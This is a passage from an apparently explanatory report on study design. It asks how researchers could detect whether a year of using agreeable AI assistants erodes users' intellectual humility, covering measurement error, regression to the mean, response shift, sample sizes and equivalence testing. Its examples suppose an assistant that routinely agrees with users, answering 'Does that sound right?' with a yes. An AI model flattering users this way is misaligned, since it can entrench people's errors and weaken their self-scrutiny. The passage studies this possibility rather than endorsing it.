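threshold = 1.96 × 0.398 ≈ 0.78 points

The √2 allows for error in both scores. If nobody's humility changed, about 95% of people's scores would change by less than 0.78 points. The score is an average of six ratings, so to pass this threshold, a person's ratings must shift by about five steps in total, such as from "agree" to "slightly agree" on five of the six statements.

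A less reliable scale has a higher threshold. Leary and colleagues found alphas of 0.82 and 0.73, which would give thresholds of 0.90 and 1.10 points with the same standard deviation. Alpha is also a poor guide to error over a year, because it doesn't account for changes in mood between occasions. In Mahjabin and Baten's control group, changes had a standard deviation of only 0.34, less than the 0.398 predicted from alpha, perhaps because people remembered their recent answers. A long study should instead measure how much scores vary in its own comparison group over the same months.

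The index is best at finding a few people who have changed a lot. The table shows what it would detect if errors followed a normal distribution.

| What happens to users | Average loss | Share with a reliable fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | 0 | 2.5% |
| Everyone loses 0.076 points (0.10 standard deviations) | 0.076 | 3.9% |
| One user in 20 loses 1.5 points | 0.075 | 7.2% |

The last two rows have almost the same average loss, but a count of reliable falls would easily miss the small loss that everyone shares. Researchers should therefore report both the average and the count. They shouldn't tell individuals that AI has made them less humble, since among 1,000 people who hadn't changed, about 25 would show a reliable fall by chance.

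Calibration tests have the same problem. Someone who knows the answers to 60% of a large pool of questions will get 12 out of 20 right on average, but could easily get 9 or 15 depending on which questions come up. This source of error alone puts the threshold for a reliable change between two 20-question tests at about 30 percentage points. The user described earlier, whose overconfidence fell from 20 points to 10, may have had luckier questions on the second test.

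### Changes that a comparison group can reveal

Averages over many people remove most random error, but answering a questionnaire again can shift everyone's score in the same direction. In one study, scores rose by 0.26 points after a humility dialogue, but the control group's scores also rose by 0.07 points straight after an unrelated conversation. Without the control group, Mahjabin and Baten would have credited the dialogue with the whole rise, even though scores rose by more than a quarter as much without it. In a study of erosion, the same upward drift would hide almost all of a true loss of 0.10 standard deviations (0.076 points on this scale).

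Taking a quiz may itself make people humbler, which matters because studies of calibration have to quiz people. *Can reasoning make you humble?*, by Ruzzante, Nuti Budini Gattai and colleagues, reports two experiments that tested this. In the first, 260 volunteers filled in the General scale, answered factual questions and filled in the scale again, all within five minutes. Their average rose from 4.10 to 4.18 out of 5. In the second, 828 Italian adults completed the scale, then two weeks later took a knowledge test and completed the scale again. Their average rose from 71.1 to 72.2 out of 100.

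These rises are about 0.14 and 0.07 standard deviations. Neither experiment had a comparison group that skipped the quiz. The scores of Mahjabin and Baten's controls rose by about 0.10 standard deviations without a quiz, so most of the first result could come from answering the scale twice. The second result is harder to explain this way, because after two weeks those controls scored slightly below their starting average. But they were Americans taking part in a different study, and a gap of this size could have many causes. Ruzzante and colleagues suggest that the questions make people think more analytically or show them how little they know, but they did not test either explanation.

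If quizzes do make people humbler, quizzing both groups may not cancel the effect. Suppose a year of AI use leaves people worse at answering questions unaided. The AI users would then do worse on the quiz, which might humble them more than the other group and hide the erosion it was meant to help detect. Researchers can reduce this risk by giving the humility scale before the quiz. They could also let a random half of each group skip the quiz at week 26, then compare the two halves' humility at week 50.

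**Regression to the mean.** People who get an unusually high score tend to score closer to the average next time, because some of them owed the first score to chance. Suppose researchers want participants with plenty of humility to lose, so they recruit people who average 6.8 on a scale where the population averages 5.9. If scores a year apart correlate at 0.7 and nothing else changes, the expected average a year later is:

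5.9 + 0.7 × (6.8 − 5.9) = 6.53

The group's score falls by 0.27 points even though nobody has become less humble. In Mahjabin and Baten's experiment, each extra point in a person's starting score was associated with a change 0.215 points less positive, but people near the top of the scale also had little room to rise.

Random assignment accounts for regression to the mean if researchers recruit everyone before dividing them into groups, because both groups will then regress equally. Regression is easier to mistake for real change when researchers look at subgroups. If the humblest users lost the most humility over a year, that would be little evidence of real change unless equally humble people in the comparison group lost less.

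### Changes in what the answers mean

A comparison group helps less if AI use changes how people interpret the questions or judge themselves. Researchers need measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of humility give the same answers, on average, whenever they fill in the questionnaire.

Configural invariance, the weakest degree, means that the same statements still group together. Metric invariance, the next degree, means that each statement is also as closely tied to humility as before. Comparing averages requires scalar invariance, which means that people at a given level of humility also give the same average answer to each statement as before.

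The General scale includes a statement about being open to learning things that contradict one's beliefs. After a year with an assistant, some users may start to count asking a chatbot questions as this kind of openness. They would then agree more strongly with the statement, though they are no readier to doubt themselves, and answer the other five as before. Researchers could detect this change in interpretation by testing whether answers to each statement change in line with the rest of the scale.

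Many studies omit tests of measurement invariance. *Fitting RI-CLPM Is Not Enough* (2026) reviewed 186 articles that used a popular statistical model for following changes within people. Of 597 measures that needed evidence of invariance over time, only 214 (36%) had any, and fewer than a fifth had evidence of scalar invariance. The tests don't always find a problem. *Modeling repeated self-reported outcome data* (2021) checked a questionnaire on depressive symptoms item by item among kidney patients and found no substantial shift over time.

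These tests compare statements with one another, so they can miss a change that affects every statement equally. If users began rating themselves more generously on all six statements, the pattern would look like a real gain in humility.

A scale can also be too easy to get full marks on. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), over 70% of participants chose the top answer for statements about openness to new information and about revising beliefs in light of evidence. As with Alfano and colleagues' scale, this could hide part of a loss in humility. Answers varied more on whether participants' own views might be as flawed as other people's, so statements like that leave more room to detect erosion.

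### When people judge themselves by a new standard

Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, use "response shift" for any change in scores that a change in the quality being measured doesn't fully explain. One cause is a change in the standard by which people rate themselves. They give the example of a patient who rates back pain at 5 out of 10, then has a far more painful kidney stone, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3.

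The term comes from research on dogmatism, which is close to the opposite of intellectual humility. *A Review of the Retrospective Pretest* (Nimon and Allen, 2007) describes how Howard and colleagues (1979) evaluated a US Air Force communication course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the course than before it. In interviews, they explained that the course had changed their view of how dogmatic they had been at the start.

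Howard's team then repeated the course with two groups. One group made the usual ratings of their own dogmatism before and after the course, and showed no change. The other group made both ratings after the course, one of how dogmatic they were now and one of how dogmatic they had been before it, and 71% reported becoming less dogmatic. The two groups' ratings of their dogmatism after the course did not differ significantly, so the different conclusions came from how they had rated their earlier selves.

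AI use could produce the reverse. Suppose a man once counted an opinion as questioned only if he had looked for the best argument against it. After a year of using an agreeable assistant, he counts an opinion as questioned whenever he asks "Does that sound right?" and gets a yes.

| | Start | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual humility | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Generosity in rating himself | +0.3 | +0.8 |
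| Questionnaire score | 5.8 | 5.8 |

A user who has lost half a point of humility may still give himself the same score if his standard for humility has also changed. A comparison group would not reveal the loss, because its members have kept their old standard. This response shift can also make an improvement look like erosion. A woman whose assistant keeps asking for her evidence may realise how seldom she had any and give herself a lower score than before, although she now checks more often.

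People also change their standards by comparing themselves with others. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 qualitative studies of health, linked such changes to patients comparing themselves with people in poorer health, with their own earlier state and with what they had expected. Users who see an assistant apologise every time someone corrects it could judge themselves less ready to admit mistakes by comparison.

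Howard's solution, now called the then-test, is to ask people at the end to rate both their present and their earlier selves, so that they apply one standard to both. In a later experiment on assertiveness, change measured this way matched coded recordings of people's behaviour better than ordinary before-and-after scores did. Forgetting doesn't seem to explain the results, because students on a course in helping skills could recall their original ratings almost exactly but now considered them wrong.

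The then-test is less promising for erosion. The man in the example would have to notice that he used to question himself more, and rate his earlier self at 6.3 by his new, more generous standard. Vanier and colleagues describe a theory that people reconstruct their past selves by starting from how they are now and adjusting for how much they expect to have changed. If he assumes he hasn't changed, he will rate his earlier self at 5.8, and the test will show no loss. Another user who has read that AI makes people arrogant may report a loss that never happened.

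*Critical examination of current response shift methods* points out that response shift is a particular risk when people rate themselves against an internal standard. Calibration tests avoid it because the researchers decide which answers are right. Asking whether someone did a specific thing in a specific argument reduces it, though the man above might still count his question to the assistant as looking for reasons he was wrong. Researchers could also have participants rate the humility of the same fictional person at the start and end of the year. If AI users rate that person as more humble the second time and the comparison group does not, the AI users' standard has probably changed.

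### How many people would a study need?

A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give a formula for comparing two groups' final scores after adjusting for their first scores. For 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, it comes to:

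n = 15.7 × (1 − r²) ÷ d²

Here n is the number of people in each group who finish the study, d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between first and last scores. Adjusting for first scores removes much of the initial variation between people, so a higher r reduces the number of people needed.

| Correlation between first and last scores | Per group for d = 0.20 | Per group for d = 0.10 | Per group for d = 0.05 |
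|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 75 | 300 | 1,190 |
| 0.8 | 140 | 565 | 2,260 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 0.5 | 295 | 1,180 | 4,710 |

Halving the effect to be detected quadruples the number of people needed. The choice of r also matters a good deal. Mahjabin and Baten's correlation of 0.90 is the most convenient figure, but it is misleading because it comes from people who answered the scale twice in one session, and the correlation will be lower over months. Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse found a correlation of 0.70 after three months for the Comprehensive scale. Walters and colleagues collected 464 correlations from 20 health trials, with follow-ups between one week and two years, and found an average of 0.50. Most of those measures concerned health, which may change more than humility does.

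If researchers assumed a correlation of 0.9 and recruited 300 people per group, but the true correlation was 0.7, they would have only about a 40% chance of detecting a loss of 0.10. Planning for 0.7 seems safer. That requires 800 people per group at the end of the year, or about 1,140 at the start if 30% drop out. The three groups proposed for the year-long study would need around 3,400 people in total to start with.

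### A loss too slow to see in three weeks

Suppose agreeable AI lowers humility by 0.01 standard deviations a week, in a straight line. The table assumes a correlation of 0.8 throughout.

| Length of study | Total loss (d) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 0.03 | 6,280 |
| 12 weeks | 0.12 | 390 |
| 26 weeks | 0.26 | 84 |
| 52 weeks | 0.52 | 21 |

A change of half a standard deviation in a year would be large, but a three-week study would need about 6,300 people per group to have a good chance of detecting change at that rate. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues had roughly 340 people per group and found no difference in humility, so its result does not rule out a loss at that rate.

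A fifth of that rate, 0.002 a week, may be more realistic. Over a year it adds up to about 0.10, which a study could detect with around 520 people per group. Over three weeks it adds up to 0.006, which would take about 157,000 people per group to detect, so lengthening a short study is much more effective than enlarging it.

The straight line is an assumption. Users might lose some humility in the first month and then no more, in which case a short study would detect most of the effect. Or the loss might begin only after they stop discussing their opinions with friends. The correlation will also fall somewhat over time, so the longer studies would need more people than the table shows.

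### What repeated measurement adds

Quarterly questionnaires would help distinguish an early loss that levels off from a steady decline, which can look the same if researchers measure humility only at the beginning and end. Repeated measurement also reduces random error. If people answer the scale twice near the end of the year instead of once, and all the scores correlate at 0.7, the number of people needed to detect a loss of 0.10 falls from 800 per group to about 565. The two occasions should be at least a few days apart so that one bad mood doesn't affect both, but not six months apart, because averaging a midyear score with a final one would understate a loss that was still growing.

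Averaging helps even more with weekly questions about disagreements. Given the variation Rudnev and colleagues found, an average over twelve disagreements would have a reliability of about 0.80, compared with 0.25 for a single one. Researchers could therefore compare each person's first twelve weeks with their last twelve. However, the first twelve weeks would already include some AI use, so the comparison would show only part of a loss that happened quickly.

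No amount of averaging removes response shift. Someone who has become more generous in rating himself will be generous every week.

### How could a study show that little or nothing was lost?

A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that AI has no effect, because the study may have been too small. Researchers can use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. They first choose the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.10 standard deviations in either direction. They then check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the groups lies entirely between −0.10 and 0.10. This is the same as running two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a loss of 0.10 or more and one to rule out a gain of that size.

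| Difference between groups | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −0.03 | −0.09 to 0.03 | Any loss is too small to matter |
| −0.03 | −0.11 to 0.05 | The study can't tell |
| −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.03 | There is a loss, but it is too small to matter |
| −0.20 | −0.26 to −0.14 | There is a loss large enough to matter |

The first two results have the same average and neither is statistically significant, but only the first is good evidence that AI did little harm. If the groups truly don't differ, a study needs about 870 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the groups differ by less than 0.10, assuming a correlation of 0.7. That is slightly more people than it needs to detect a loss of 0.10.

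Researchers have to use their judgement to choose the limit, and they should do so before they see the data. On the General scale, an average drop of 0.10 standard deviations is less than half a step on one of the six statements, but it could come from one user in 20 losing a great deal. A limit is easier to defend if it concerns behaviour. For example, researchers might decide that a rise of three percentage points in overconfidence on topics people hadn't discussed with the AI would matter, because people would then act on noticeably more wrong answers.

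The limit also has to fit the length of the study. Ruling out a loss of 0.10 over three weeks doesn't rule out a much larger loss over a year. If losses accumulate at a constant rate, a three-week study would have to rule out a loss of about 0.006 to show that a year's loss would be below 0.10.
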